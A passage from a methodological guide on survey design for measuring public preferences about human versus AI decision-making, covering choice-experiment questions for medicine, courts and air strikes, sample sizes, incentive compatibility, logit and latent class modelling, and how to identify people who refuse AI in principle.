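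The cancer questions could be adapted as follows for a verdict in a criminal trial and the choice of a target for an air strike.

| Attribute | Criminal verdict | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The same four degrees, with a judge | The same four degrees, with an officer |
| Errors | 10, 20, 40 or 80 innocent people convicted per 1,000 defendants | 10, 20, 40 or 80 civilian buildings hit per 1,000 strikes |
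| Time | 1 to 12 months until the verdict | 1 to 60 minutes until the strike |
| Cost | Extra tax per household | Extra tax per household |
| Who must pay compensation | The court service, a public fund or nobody | The armed forces, a public fund or nobody |
| Appeal | A panel of judges can or cannot decide again | Victims can or cannot demand an independent inquiry |

The error rates are the same as in the cancer example, so a difference between settings can't come from the range of error rates. The questions in all three settings should ask about a rule for everyone, and use the tax instead of the hospital fee, because nobody personally chooses who selects the targets in a war.

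Some parts don't carry over neatly. "Appeal" means less for an air strike than in a hospital, because an inquiry can't reverse the strike. Choosing "neither" would mean no strike at all, and a respondent might pick it because he opposes the war. Sentencing would be harder to include than a verdict, because there is no correct sentence to count errors against. A researcher could count how often people who committed similar crimes get very different sentences, but that measures only consistency, and a court could be consistently too harsh.

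Errors also differ in how bad they are. Suppose people would accept 20 extra missed cancers for a human doctor but only five extra wrongful convictions for a human judge. They might care less about having a human judge than a human doctor, or they might think a wrongful conviction is worse than a missed cancer. The tax helps separate these explanations because it is measured in the same unit in every setting. The researcher can use it to calculate what people would pay for a human decision and, separately, what they would pay to prevent one error.

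### How many people to ask

A common rule for the minimum number of respondents is

n ≥ 500c / (t × a)

where n is the number of people, t is the number of questions each person answers, a is the number of options per question without counting "neither", and c is the largest number of levels of any attribute. With four levels, eight questions and two options, this gives 500 × 4 / (8 × 2) = 125 people for each decision studied. Each of the four degrees of human control would then appear 500 times in their questions.

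Eight questions is a reasonable number. In interviews for the Kenyan project *Assessing preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) delivery services via online pharmacies*, most people said they could answer seven to ten questions before getting tired.

A sample of 125 is the minimum. Orme (2019), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*, writes that the 500 in the formula was meant for researchers who can't afford more, and that 1,000 would be better, which doubles the sample to 250. The formula also assumes that each attribute has the same effect whatever the levels of the others. To learn whether people mind an AI decision less when the AI makes fewer errors, the researcher has to study two attributes together. The value of c is then the product of their numbers of levels, 4 × 4 = 16, and the minimum rises to 500 people. Orme also recommends about 200 people in each group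 that a researcher wants to compare, such as patients who have had cancer and patients who haven't.

The rule doesn't account for how strong people's preferences are, and weak preferences need larger samples to detect. *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features* compared several ways of setting sample sizes, including this rule, on 5,199 simulated designs. Depending on the method, between 20% and 40% of the designs had less than the conventional 80% chance of detecting their weakest effect. The paper proposes at least 150 choices for each weight to be estimated. If the cancer example treats errors, waiting time and cost as simple numerical scales, it has nine weights and needs 169 people. The required sample can be much larger when it is calculated directly from trial data. *The value of social interactions and incentives*, a study of a contact tracing tool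 in Singapore, needed 1,481 respondents by that method.

A larger sample would also measure the share of refusers more precisely. If 20% of 125 respondents always chose the doctor, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 27%. With 500 respondents, the margin would be about 3.5 points. A sample of 500 per decision seems a sensible target. Five decisions would then need 2,500 people if each person answers about only one.

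### Piloting, registering and reporting

A pilot, or small trial run of the survey, should begin with a few people who explain their thinking aloud as they answer. The interviewer can ask what they think the doctor does in each option, whether they believe the error rates, and whether 20 missed cancers in 1,000 seems different from 40. A larger trial with perhaps 100 people can then show whether anyone ignores an attribute and whether answers become careless towards the end. The researcher can also test whether the order of the attributes affects answers, since people may pay more attention to whatever comes first. Randomising the order between respondents prevents it from favouring one attribute in the results.

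Before collecting the main data, the researcher should preregister the study by publicly filing a dated plan. Szinay and colleagues registered theirs on the Open Science Framework, an online archive for research plans and data. A plan for a study of human control should include the exact questions, the sample size, the main comparisons and, most importantly, the definition of a refuser. A person who picks the doctor in all eight questions may be a refuser or may not be reading the questions. A researcher who decides whom to exclude after seeing the results could remove the strongest supporters of human control as careless respondents, or count careless respondents as supporters.

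The DIRECT checklist covers what to publish after a discrete choice experiment. Ride, Goranitis and colleagues (2024) describe how they developed it in *A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*. They reduced 313 possible items from earlier guides and reviews to 48, then asked 45 experts which mattered most. The final checklist has 26 items covering the study's purpose, its attributes and levels, the design, the survey, the sample, the analysis and the results. Among other things, researchers should publish a sample question with its instructions, explain how they chose the attributes, say what they tested in the pilot, and report whether they removed any respondents and why.

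The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can satisfy every item and still have a narrow range or a vague level. It also has no item for listing the attributes that researchers considered and rejected. Ride and colleagues dropped that item after the experts gave it low priority, but readers of a study on human control need the list. If the researcher left out liability, for example, some of the weight on "a doctor decides" may come from people who wanted someone they could sue.

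## Giving respondents a reason to answer truthfully

A respondent can understand a question and still give an answer that doesn't match what he wants. Suppose a health ministry commissions the cancer questions to help it decide whether to ban AI diagnosis. One respondent would accept up to 20 extra missed cancers per 1,000 patients to keep a doctor in charge. He believes doctors actually miss about 10 more than AI does, so he supports the ban. One question offers him a doctor who misses 40 more than the AI. He would prefer the AI in that case, but he picks the doctor because he expects the ministry to count how often people do so. In the data he looks like a refuser. A respondent who wants AI diagnosis brought in quickly has the opposite incentive.

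Economists call this strategic answering, which means giving the answer most likely to produce the result the respondent wants. A strategic answer can be truthful, as the economists Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina pointed out in an early paper on survey incentives, printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). Whether the truth is the best strategy depends on the form of the question and on what respondents think will happen to their answers.

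### Voting for the second-best option

Strategic answers can also hide demand for human control. Suppose the ministry asks a panel of thirty patients to choose one of three rules and will probably adopt the most popular. One patient most wants a doctor to decide alone but thinks few of the others agree. The table gives invented figures for how much she values each rule (its utility to her) and how likely she thinks the ministry is to adopt it.

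| Rule | Utility to her | Chance if she picks "doctor alone" | Chance if she picks "AI, doctor can overrule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 10 | 5% | 4% |
| AI, doctor can overrule | 7 | 45% | 50% |
| AI alone | 0 | 50% | 46% |

Her expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If she picks her favourite, she expects 0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 7 + 0.50 × 0 = 3.65. If she picks the AI that a doctor can overrule, she expects 0.04 × 10 + 0.50 × 7 + 0.46 × 0 = 3.90. She does better by naming her second choice. If many patients reason the same way, the ministry will conclude that hardly anyone wants doctors to decide alone.

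Her best answer changes if she has no idea what the others will choose. She might then think that each rule has a 40% chance of winning if she picks it and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Picking the doctor gives her 6.1 on average and picking her second choice gives her 5.8, so she should tell the truth. Carson and Groves (2010) note in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, a commentary on their 2007 theory, that truthful answers are best for respondents with no idea what others will choose if the most popular option wins. Most people probably have some idea of what others think about AI, so they can't count on the truthful answer being best.

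Some researchers try to prevent exaggeration by warning respondents that people often say yes in surveys to things they would vote against in reality. Carson and Groves object that this warning gives respondents new information about other people. A respondent might revise her guess about which rules are popular and change her answer without becoming more truthful. Carson and Groves have fewer objections to reminding respondents to think about what they can afford.

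### When a single yes-or-no question works

A question with only two possible answers removes the temptation to vote for a second choice. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw from Carson and Groves's theory four conditions that together make such a question incentive compatible:

1. Respondents care about the outcome.
2. The authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead.
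3. Respondents vote yes or no on a single project.
4. A higher share of yes votes never makes the project less likely, and at least sometimes makes it more likely.

The third condition also implies that the authority would carry out the project exactly as the question describes it.

Suppose an AI decides appeals against parking fines, and a city asks residents whether human officials should take over the job for an extra $10 a year in tax. The officials are the project and the AI is the status quo. If P is the chance that the city adopts the project, a resident's expected utility is

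P × U(project) + (1 − P) × U(status quo)

Her vote can change only P. Subtracting her expected utility after a truthful vote from her expected utility after a false one leaves

change = [P(false) − P(true)] × [U(project) − U(status quo)]

where P(true) is the chance of adoption if she votes truthfully and P(false) is the chance if she doesn't. Say she values the officials at 8 and the AI at 5, and her yes vote raises the chance of adoption from 40% to 41%. A false no would change her expected utility by (0.40 − 0.41) × (8 − 5) = −0.03. Her neighbour values the officials at 5 and the AI at 8, so his truthful vote is no. A false yes would change his by (0.41 − 0.40) × (5 − 8) = −0.03.

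The result is never positive, because a false vote can only lower the chance of the outcome the voter prefers, whether that is the project or the status quo. This holds however the other residents vote, so nobody gains by guessing what they will do.

The incentive to answer truthfully can be zero, though. A resident who is certain that most people in the city have already made up their minds believes that her vote changes nothing, so she loses nothing by voting falsely. She may still tell the truth out of habit or politeness, but in theory she has no reason to. This is why researchers care so much about consequentiality. According to the paper in the Environmental Law Institute volume, an advisory survey gives people the same incentives as a binding referendum, provided that the government is more likely to act when more people are in favour. Carson and Groves cite a survey about water supply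 in Rhode Island that officials used in making policy. At a price of $250, 48% of respondents were in favour, and in a later binding vote 46% were.

Whether payment is compulsory matters more for questions about a personal choice than for questions about a rule for everyone. If a clinic asks patients whether they would pay $50 to have a doctor read their scan, anyone who might someday want this has a reason to say yes, because a yes may persuade the clinic to offer the service and the patient can decide later whether to buy it. If the clinic already offers it, patients have a reason to say the price is too high, even if they would pay it, because the clinic might then lower it. With a tax, people can't decide later whether to pay. A personal question can still encourage truthful answers if the clinic will impose one of two arrangements on all its patients, such as a slower reading by a doctor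 or a faster one by AI.

Incentives also can't make respondents believe the terms stated in the question. A resident who expects the $10 tax to become $20 will answer truthfully, but about a $20 tax.

The main drawback of asking each person only one question is that it gives the researcher little information. If 500 people answer eight questions each, they make 4,000 choices. With one question each, the researcher would need 4,000 people to get as many.

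### Why a series of questions is harder

Vossler and colleagues extended the proof to choice experiments in which each question sets one project against the status quo. The extension also requires that the authority carry out at most one project, that each project match exactly one policy the authority might adopt, and that each vote affect the chance of that policy and no other (independence between questions). A respondent then cannot gain by voting falsely on several questions, because the total effect is the sum of the separate effects, none of which is positive.

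The man who supported the ban on AI diagnosis didn't see the questions as independent. He treated a question about 40 extra missed cancers as another chance to support a ban that he expected to cause 10. His reasoning was sensible, because a ministry can't choose how many cancers doctors miss, and people who see eight versions of the same decision will assume that someone will add up the answers. Vossler and colleagues doubt that all respondents in a field survey will hold beliefs that meet the conditions.

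Costs that change from question to question cause a similar problem. Carson and Groves describe respondents who refuse a public good because they saw it, or something similar, at a lower price earlier in the survey. After seeing a question in which a rule to keep doctors adds $50 to her taxes, a woman may reject the same rule at $100 because she thinks the government could do it for $50, even though she would pay $100. Her answers would understate how much she values human control.

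Researchers can reduce these problems but probably can't remove them. They can compare each proposed rule with present practice, since the proof doesn't cover pairs of new rules. They can also tell respondents to treat every question as if it were the only one. Vossler and colleagues suggest giving this instruction to only part of the sample, to see whether it changes the answers, and asking respondents afterwards how they thought the questions were connected.

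### The Quebec tree-planting experiment

Vossler and colleagues tested how much these conditions matter in practice. They recruited 220 people in Quebec City, mostly through university mailing lists, and asked each of them to vote on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland. The proposals differed in length, number of rows, location and the cost to each participant, which ranged from 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions:

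- In the first version, a roll of a die selected one of the 12 proposals. The researchers then adopted it with a probability equal to its share of yes votes, and if they did, everyone in the session paid.
- In the second, each vote put a coloured chip in a bag, and a single draw decided which proposal, if any, went ahead. The odds were the same as with the die, but participants could less easily see that their votes were independent.
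- In the third, participants knew that they might have to pay, but not how their votes would decide the outcome.
- The fourth was an advisory survey. Nobody paid, and participants knew only that a government agency would receive the results.

The three versions with real payments gave statistically indistinguishable results, so participants didn't seem to need a clear explanation of the rule. Willingness to pay was higher in the advisory survey. For a typical roadside planting, it averaged C$59.63, 32% more than the C$45.05 in the version with the die.

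After the votes, the researchers asked everyone how much they believed public authorities would take their choices into account. In the advisory group, 30 of the 55 people answered "moderately" or more, and 25 expected a weak influence or none. Without those 25, the advisory answers no longer differed significantly from those in any of the paid versions. Few people seem to have voted strategically. Only one person in the advisory group said that thinking about other people's votes had affected their own, compared with a quarter of the group that paid under an unknown rule. Vossler and colleagues suspect that people found the link between their answers and government policy too obscure to exploit.

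This is encouraging for advisory surveys, but 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers also didn't assign beliefs at random, so participants who trusted the authorities to listen may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, and these differences could explain part of the result. Few people feel strongly about rows of trees, and Vossler and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for contentious topics on which people have fixed political views. Machines that sentence criminals or choose targets are likely to be such a topic.

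A survey on human control should ask the same question about influence and report the results with and without the people who give low answers. People who distrust the government may also distrust AI, so dropping them could remove many of the refusers. The researcher could also tell a random half of the sample in detail who will receive the results and what decision they will inform. Because the halves are random, existing trust in government can't explain a difference between their answers. What respondents are told must be true, so before writing the survey, the researcher has to arrange for a ministry, court service or regulator to use the results.

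### Methods that don't rely on political influence

Three other methods give people a reason to be truthful without asking them to believe that they can influence policy.

In random binding, researchers announce in advance that they will draw one of each person's choices at random and carry it out. Any question might be the one that counts, so people should answer each as if it were the only one. This works well in a laboratory, where participants can watch the draw. Carson and Groves doubt that it works as well in a government survey, because respondents may not believe that officials would ignore all their other answers.

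The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak price draw, proposed in 1964, measures exactly how much someone would pay. A patient states the most she would pay for a human to read her scan, and the clinic draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she gets the human reading and pays the drawn price. If it is higher, she pays nothing and an AI reads the scan. Suppose the human reading is worth $60 to her. If she says $100 and the clinic draws $80, she pays $20 more than it is worth to her. If she says $30 and the clinic draws $50, she misses a reading that would have left her $10 better off. She avoids both mistakes by stating her true value of $60.

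The patient must believe that her figure won't influence the price. The paper in the Environmental Law Institute volume argues that this requirement is the weak point in surveys, since an agency that learns the maximum people would pay could obviously use it to set the price. The method also assumes that people weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, but not everyone does.

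Choice-matching (Cvitanić and colleagues, 2019) is for cases in which researchers can't deliver what they are asking about. Respondents answer the researcher's main question and a second question with real consequences. The researcher groups people who answered the first question similarly, and a respondent's payment may then depend on how the others in the group answered the second. If people who think alike about the first question also think alike about the second, each respondent does best by answering truthfully, which puts them in the group that shares their views.

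*Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) tested the method in Warsaw with data from early 2021. The researchers asked residents how much extra tax they would pay each year for five years to have solar panels in the city's public spaces. They also asked them how to split 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. Everyone knew that three randomly chosen people would be paid according to their own splits. Half the sample also learned that three more people would be paid according to the average split of respondents who had named a similar amount for the solar panels. Someone in this half who wanted to keep most of the money therefore had a reason not to exaggerate their support for the panels, because they might be grouped with more generous people, whose average split would give more of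 the money to the foundation.

The final sample had 195 people. The mean answer to the tax question was 300 zloty with choice-matching and 198 zloty without it, and the medians were 120 and 100 zloty. A few very large answers affected the means, but a rank-based test also found a significant difference.

This question let people name any amount, which gave some of them a reason to answer too low. Someone who thinks the panels will cost more than they are worth to him should answer zero, to make the project less likely. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that choice-matching raised answers by removing some of this understatement. Their explanation is plausible, although people in surveys also often promise more than they would pay. The researchers couldn't confirm it because nobody knows what the panels were really worth to each respondent.

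Their evidence for the key assumption, that people who answer alike think alike, is weak. The correlation between the solar and forest answers was only 0.145 over the whole sample (1 would be a perfect match), and 0.194 in the choice-matching half. The correlation respondents expected matters even more than the real one. Zawojska and Krawczyk later asked 166 other people to predict how the two answers were related. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, 50% to 54% expected people who gave more to the forest to offer more for solar panels, and 25% to 29% expected the opposite. If the original respondents thought the same way, nearly half of them had no clear reason to think that answering truthfully would benefit them. The method is also hard to explain. Only 58% of the choice-matching group said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% of the others.

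### Whether feeling responsible distorts the answer

These methods assume that answers become more accurate when they have consequences. Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, argue that consequences can also distort answers. People care about being responsible for a choice as well as about its result. They may feel proud or guilty, or worry about what the choice says about them. None of this applies if somebody else makes the decision. The paper cites an experiment in which people either chose between two payment schemes or said which would satisfy them more if it came about without their involvement. More people chose the scheme that paid another participant extra than said it would satisfy them more.

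A respondent who believes that her survey answer could change the rules of war might choose a human officer because she doesn't want to be the person who let a machine kill. If the government made the decision without asking her, she might prefer whichever arrangement hit fewer civilian buildings. To measure this second preference, Comerford and Lades would have her believe that her answer can't influence the outcome, which is the opposite of consequentiality. They accept that people may then answer carelessly, and recommend whichever approach produces the smaller error in each case. They also suggest that some people may be reluctant to leave decisions to algorithms partly because they want to be responsible for their own choices.

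How much this objection matters depends on how the results will be used. A patient who chooses between a doctor and an AI will be responsible for her choice, so her feelings about that responsibility belong in the measurement. Such feelings also belong in a survey meant to show how citizens would vote on a rule, because voters feel responsible too. The objection matters more if a government wants to know how satisfied people would be under a rule it imposes. The government could ask half the sample which rule they would choose, and the other half which rule would satisfy them more if it were adopted without consulting them. If far more people in the first group favour human control, some of the demand comes from not wanting to be responsible for the alternative.

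### Choosing a method for each kind of decision

Medicine offers the best opportunities for real choices. A clinic that uses both radiologists and an approved AI could have patients make several choices between readings with different waits and fees, then carry out one of those choices at random. To study the fee alone, it could use the price draw. But no clinic could deliberately give a patient a reader who misses 80 cancers in 1,000, so the trade-off between human control and errors can only be studied in a survey. If the survey also includes waits and fees, the researcher can compare those answers with patients' real choices at the clinic.

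A court can't roll a die to decide who judges a defendant. In small civil disputes, both sides could agree to take part, but each would consider whether a judge or an AI was more likely to favour them, so their choices would reveal little about who they think should decide such cases. The better method here is to ask the public a single yes-or-no question, as part of a real government consultation, about a rule that would apply to everyone and come with a tax. The researcher can vary the number of wrongful convictions in the question from one respondent to the next, so that each person sees only one version and has no series of answers to coordinate. This takes a much larger sample than a choice experiment, but strategic answers are likely on such a contested subject.

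Consequentiality will be hardest to establish for military decisions, because few people will believe that a survey can change how an army selects its targets. Choice-matching doesn't depend on that belief. A researcher could ask people how many more civilian buildings they would accept being hit per 1,000 strikes to keep an officer in charge, and then have them split $100 between themselves and a group that campaigns for human control of weapons. However, the two answers might not be related. A pacifist, for example, might give the group all $100 and still refuse to accept any extra hits. The researcher should first ask a separate sample to predict how the answers are related, as Zawojska and Krawczyk recommend. If most of that sample don't expect a clear link, an ordinary survey with a question about perceived influence is easier to understand, and the answers will probably be no less truthful.

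Researchers need different methods to measure how people want small and large AI decisions supervised, because people who would let an agent book their holiday unchecked may still want humans to supervise a system whose mistakes could harm millions. For small decisions, the choice can be real. Participants could give an AI agent a task such as booking a trip on a fixed budget, choose whether to pay a person to check its work, and lose part of the budget if the agent makes a mistake. Random binding would work well here, and unlike in medicine, researchers could vary the error rate without risking anyone's health. For rules on supervising the most powerful systems, researchers need to ask the same kind of public yes-or-no question as they would for rules on courts.

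## Estimating preferences and separating a strong preference from a refusal

The researcher uses the thousands of choices from the survey to estimate a weight for each attribute. An average weight can be misleading because two populations can give almost the same answers about today's AI but very different answers about a much better one, if a quarter of one population will never accept AI.

### From utility to the chance of a choice

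Suppose a patient can have a difficult diagnosis made by a doctor or by an AI. Researchers split the utility of each option into two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the sum of each attribute's level multiplied by its weight. ε (epsilon) is the part the researcher can't see, such as a slip of the finger or the patient's memory of a rude doctor, and the model treats it as random.

The patient chooses the AI if its utility is higher, which means that

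ε(doctor) − ε(AI) < V(AI) − V(doctor)

The researcher can calculate the right-hand side, D, for any set of weights. The researcher then needs the chance that the difference between the two random parts is smaller than D, which depends on how those parts are distributed. The logit model assumes that each ε is an independent draw from the type I extreme value distribution. The chance that a draw falls below x is then exp(−exp(−x)), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

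Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, gives the remaining steps:

1. Pretend that ε(AI) has a known value, s. The patient chooses the AI if ε(doctor) is below s + D, which has probability exp(−exp(−(s + D))).
2. Since s is unknown, average this probability over every possible s, giving each one its density, exp(−s) × exp(−exp(−s)).
3. Write t for exp(−s). The average becomes the integral of exp(−t × (1 + exp(−D))) as t runs from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−D)).

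So the chance that the patient chooses the AI is

P(AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)) = exp(V(AI)) / [exp(V(AI)) + exp(V(doctor))]

If the options are equally good, D is 0 and the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when D is 1 and 95% when D is 3. A small improvement in the AI therefore changes the most choices when people are evenly divided.

To estimate the weights, a computer tries different values, calculates the probability of each choice people made, and multiplies these probabilities together. It keeps the weights that give the largest product.

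With three or more options, the formula's denominator has one term for each. The odds between any two options then don't depend on which others are available, which can be unrealistic. Suppose half of patients choose the doctor and half the AI, and the hospital adds a second, nearly identical AI. The model predicts that each option will get a third of the choices, but the two AIs would more plausibly split the half that the first one had.

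### Two invented populations

Suppose that doctors make the correct diagnosis in 65% of cases, and that the survey gives these weights, which are invented:

- 0.90 for a decision by a doctor instead of an AI
- 0.12 for each percentage point of accuracy
- −0.015 for each dollar of cost

Having a doctor adds 0.90 to utility and each dollar subtracts 0.015, so a price of $60 (0.90 / 0.015) cancels the value of having a doctor. Each point of accuracy adds 0.12, so a doctor is worth as much as 7.5 points of accuracy (0.90 / 0.12). The same division works for a rule that applies to everyone if the cost is public. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, divided by the weight on the total cost to the government.

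If the AI costs the same and is 10 points more accurate, D is 0.12 × 10 − 0.90 = 0.30, and people choose the AI 57% of the time. If it is 30 points more accurate, D is 2.70 and people choose the AI 94% of the time.

In a second invented population, 25% are refusers. The other 75% put a weight of only 0.30 on having a doctor, so they would give up $20 or 2.5 points of accuracy to have one. Their other weights are the same as before. When the AI is 10 points better, 71% of this group choose it, which is 53% of the whole population. When it is 30 points better, 96% of the group choose it, which is 72% of the whole population.

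| How much more accurate the AI is | Share choosing the AI, no refusers | Share choosing the AI, 25% refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 29% | 32% |
| 5 points | 43% | 43% |
| 10 points | 57% | 53% |
| 20 points | 82% | 67% |
| 30 points | 94% | 72% |

Up to 10 points, the populations differ by about four percentage points at most, which a survey of a few hundred people could easily miss. At 30 points, they differ by more than 20 percentage points. People in the first population prefer doctors, but nearly all of them would choose a good enough AI. In the second, a quarter insist on a doctor, so the AI can never get more than 75% of the choices.

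Suppose a researcher surveyed the second population, tested only AI advantages of 0, 5 and 10 points, and fitted a single set of weights. The results would suggest that people would give up about 8 points of accuracy for a doctor, although nobody has that preference. Three quarters would give up 2.5 points, and the rest would give up any number. The same weights would predict that 13% of people would still choose the doctor over an AI that was 30 points better, but 28% actually would.

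### Three models of how people differ

The calculation with a single set of weights is called a conditional logit. *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments*, by Hauber, González and colleagues, describes it as one of the most common ways to analyse these surveys. It assumes that everyone has the same weights and that people differ only in the random part. According to *Implementation preferences for the management of sexually transmitted infections*, the results describe the "average" individual. The model also treats eight answers from one person like single answers from eight people, so it ignores that the same respondent chose the doctor every time.

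A mixed logit gives each person their own weights, which apply to all of that person's answers. The researcher assumes a shape for the distribution of each weight across the population, then estimates the distribution's average and spread. McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that a mixed logit with a suitable distribution of weights can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

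Researchers almost always choose the normal distribution, or bell curve. *A Break from the Norm?* (Buckell, Wreford and colleagues, 2025) reviewed health studies from 2022 and found it in 736 of the 746 cases where a study named its distribution. A bell curve has one peak, so it can't show a separate group of refusers. It would have to widen to include them, which would distort the estimates for everyone else.

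Buckell and colleagues show how much the assumed distribution of preferences can matter. They simulated a population with more than one peak in its preferences for branded drugs, and the normal distribution missed the separate peaks. They also reanalysed a survey of 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters. They estimated that the average person would need a discount of $5.90 to accept menthol flavour instead of tobacco when they used normal distributions, and $12.78 when they used a more flexible one. The predicted market shares hardly changed, however. A normal distribution may therefore be good enough for forecasting choices like those in the survey, but it's a poor guide to how many people would refuse even a much better AI.

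A latent class model assumes that the population consists of a few groups. People within a group have the same weights, and the model estimates each group's weights and size. Researchers don't know the number of groups in advance, so they try several numbers and compare how well the resulting models fit the data, as *Public preferences for primary care provision in Germany* explains. This model suits the second invented population because it consists of two groups.

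The researcher can also define one class as refusers by making its weight on a human decision too large for anything in the survey to outweigh, and use the model to estimate what share of people belong to it. Refusers still care about accuracy when both options have a doctor, so their accuracy weight shouldn't be zero. If the researcher estimates all the classes without this constraint, one might appear to value a doctor at 50 points of accuracy in a survey that never offered more than 30. People in that class made no trade-off within the range shown, so the figure of 50 is an extrapolation.

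In their usual forms, all three models assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. The amount of noise can't be measured separately from the weights, so the models fix it at a standard size. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows that a noisier respondent's weights all shrink in the same proportion. Suppose tired respondents have half the weights of the first invented population. They would still pay $60 for a doctor, because the ratio hasn't changed, but they would choose the AI that is 30 points better only 79% of the time instead of 94%.

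Noise can therefore look like refusal. Questions in which the AI has no advantage help distinguish the two, because tired respondents choose the AI 39% of the time, alert respondents 29%, and refusers never. Using a model that lets weights vary between people doesn't solve the problem. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* warns that the bias in such models can be very large when the amount of noise also varies. Comparisons between groups, such as old and young respondents, should use ratios of weights.

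### How to find the refusers

Counting everyone who chose the human every time as a refuser would include people who only have a strong preference. Suppose a man would give up 25 points of accuracy to have a human doctor. If the AI is 10 points more accurate in all eight questions, he has an 86% chance of choosing the doctor in each question and a 29% chance of choosing the doctor in all eight. If the AI is 30 points more accurate, the chance that he chooses the doctor all eight times is well below 0.1%. The survey should therefore include some very large differences in accuracy to distinguish him from a refuser.

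Every respondent should also get a question in which the doctor is the dominated option: the AI is more accurate, faster and cheaper, and no worse in any other way. Anyone who chooses the AI isn't a refuser, unless they clicked carelessly. Choosing the doctor is weaker evidence of refusal, since the AI's advantages might still be too small to sway someone with a strong preference.

Inattention is easier to rule out. In the attention test, respondents choose between two doctors, one of whom is worse in every way, and refusers who read carefully will pick the better one. If the human option is on the left in half the questions and on the right in the rest, someone who always clicks the same side won't look like a refuser.

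After the last question, the researcher should ask people who always chose the human to explain why in their own words. The researcher can then sort the explanations as Mun and colleagues did, by whether people appealed to a rule or weighed harms and benefits. The researcher can also show people a list of possible reasons, but only after they have given their own, so that the list doesn't influence their explanations.

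| Reason given | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "I didn't believe the AI would make so few mistakes." | A performance objection |
| "I would accept an AI that was better than any of these." | The range was too narrow |
| "Nobody should put a price on a diagnosis." | A protest at the question |
| "An AI should not make this decision, however good it is." | A refusal in principle |

A protest against the price is easy to mistake for a refusal of AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in experiments described by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, found that people reacted with moral outrage when asked to trade certain values for money. Someone that angry about the price may pick the familiar option every time, even if they have no objection to AI. The researcher can give these respondents one more choice, without a price, between a doctor and an AI that misses fewer cancers. Those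 who now choose the AI were objecting to the price.

These checks will sometimes give conflicting results. One respondent may choose the AI twice and then say that no AI should ever make a diagnosis, while another may always choose the doctor but give no reason. The study should report a low and a high figure for the share of refusers. The low figure counts only attentive people who always chose the human and gave a principled reason. The high figure adds attentive people who always chose the human but gave an unclear reason or none.

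The results should also report refusers separately, because they have no finite willingness to pay. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) points out that if even one person would give up any amount to have a human do the task, the average is infinite. For the second invented population, the useful summary is that 25% refuse and the rest would pay $20.

### Whether refusals last

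Psychologists have studied refusals like these for decades, mostly in relation to nature and human life. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used the title term for absolute values that people resist trading for anything else, particularly money. Lim and Baron give the example of someone who, when asked how many animal species should be allowed to die out each year, answers "none" under any circumstances. Tetlock and colleagues call such values sacred when a moral community treats them as having infinite significance.

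Baron and Spranca theorize that protected values are rules about actions that apply whatever the consequences. Refusing to let a machine sentence a defendant would be an example. The Harvard survey that found about 12% of occupations off limits to AI measured a similar belief, but it didn't test whether people would keep that belief when challenged.

Baron and Leshner tested whether people keep such refusals after looking for exceptions, though for other values. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and the students rejected 57% of them however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. The students succeeded in about half of the cases but changed only 10% of their refusals. In a later online experiment with 63 people, refusals fell from 48% to 34% for issues on which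 people had looked for exceptions and stayed almost the same for other issues.

Baron and Leshner found that refusals based on protected values also weakened when harm was unlikely. Another 49 people considered whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. In some cases they said the wheat would be unacceptable if it did any harm, or even if it did none. Yet they approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

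That seems too sweeping. Their samples were small and mostly students, and asking people to think of exceptions may suggest that the researcher wants some. In the online experiment, about a third of the answers were still refusals afterwards. In another experiment, the overall fall was only from 57% to 54%, which wasn't statistically significant. There is also evidence that strong protected values are unusually stable. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, rewording an outcome as a gain or a loss changed the choices of people with few protected values, but not those of people with strong ones.

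The wording of a question can also affect whether people refuse. According to *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), some people will sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to make a gain. A survey could describe the same AI to a random half of the sample as preventing 30 deaths and to the other half as saving 30 more patients. If many more people refuse in one half, some of the refusals depend on the wording.

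None of these experiments was about AI, so a study of human control should test its own refusers. It could ask a random half of the sample to imagine a case in which they would accept the AI's decision, such as an emergency in a remote clinic with no doctor, and then let them change their answers. For balance, it should also ask people who accepted the AI to imagine a case in which they would insist on a human. Answers that people keep after this are better evidence of a settled view. The study should still publish the original answers, because voters and patients usually won't have been challenged in this way.

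Baron and Leshner also suggest measuring trade-offs where the stakes are small and extrapolating to larger ones. They admit people might not accept the extrapolation. Someone who would let an AI make one diagnosis in 10,000, when no doctor is available, might not let it make all of them.

### What average effects leave out

Political scientists who run conjoint experiments often skip the logit model and report simpler averages. A marginal mean is the share of times people chose an option when it had a certain level, such as a human making the decision, averaged over the options' other features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of preferences for AI rules, uses marginal means as its main measure. The average marginal component effect is the change in the chance that people choose an option when one level replaces another.

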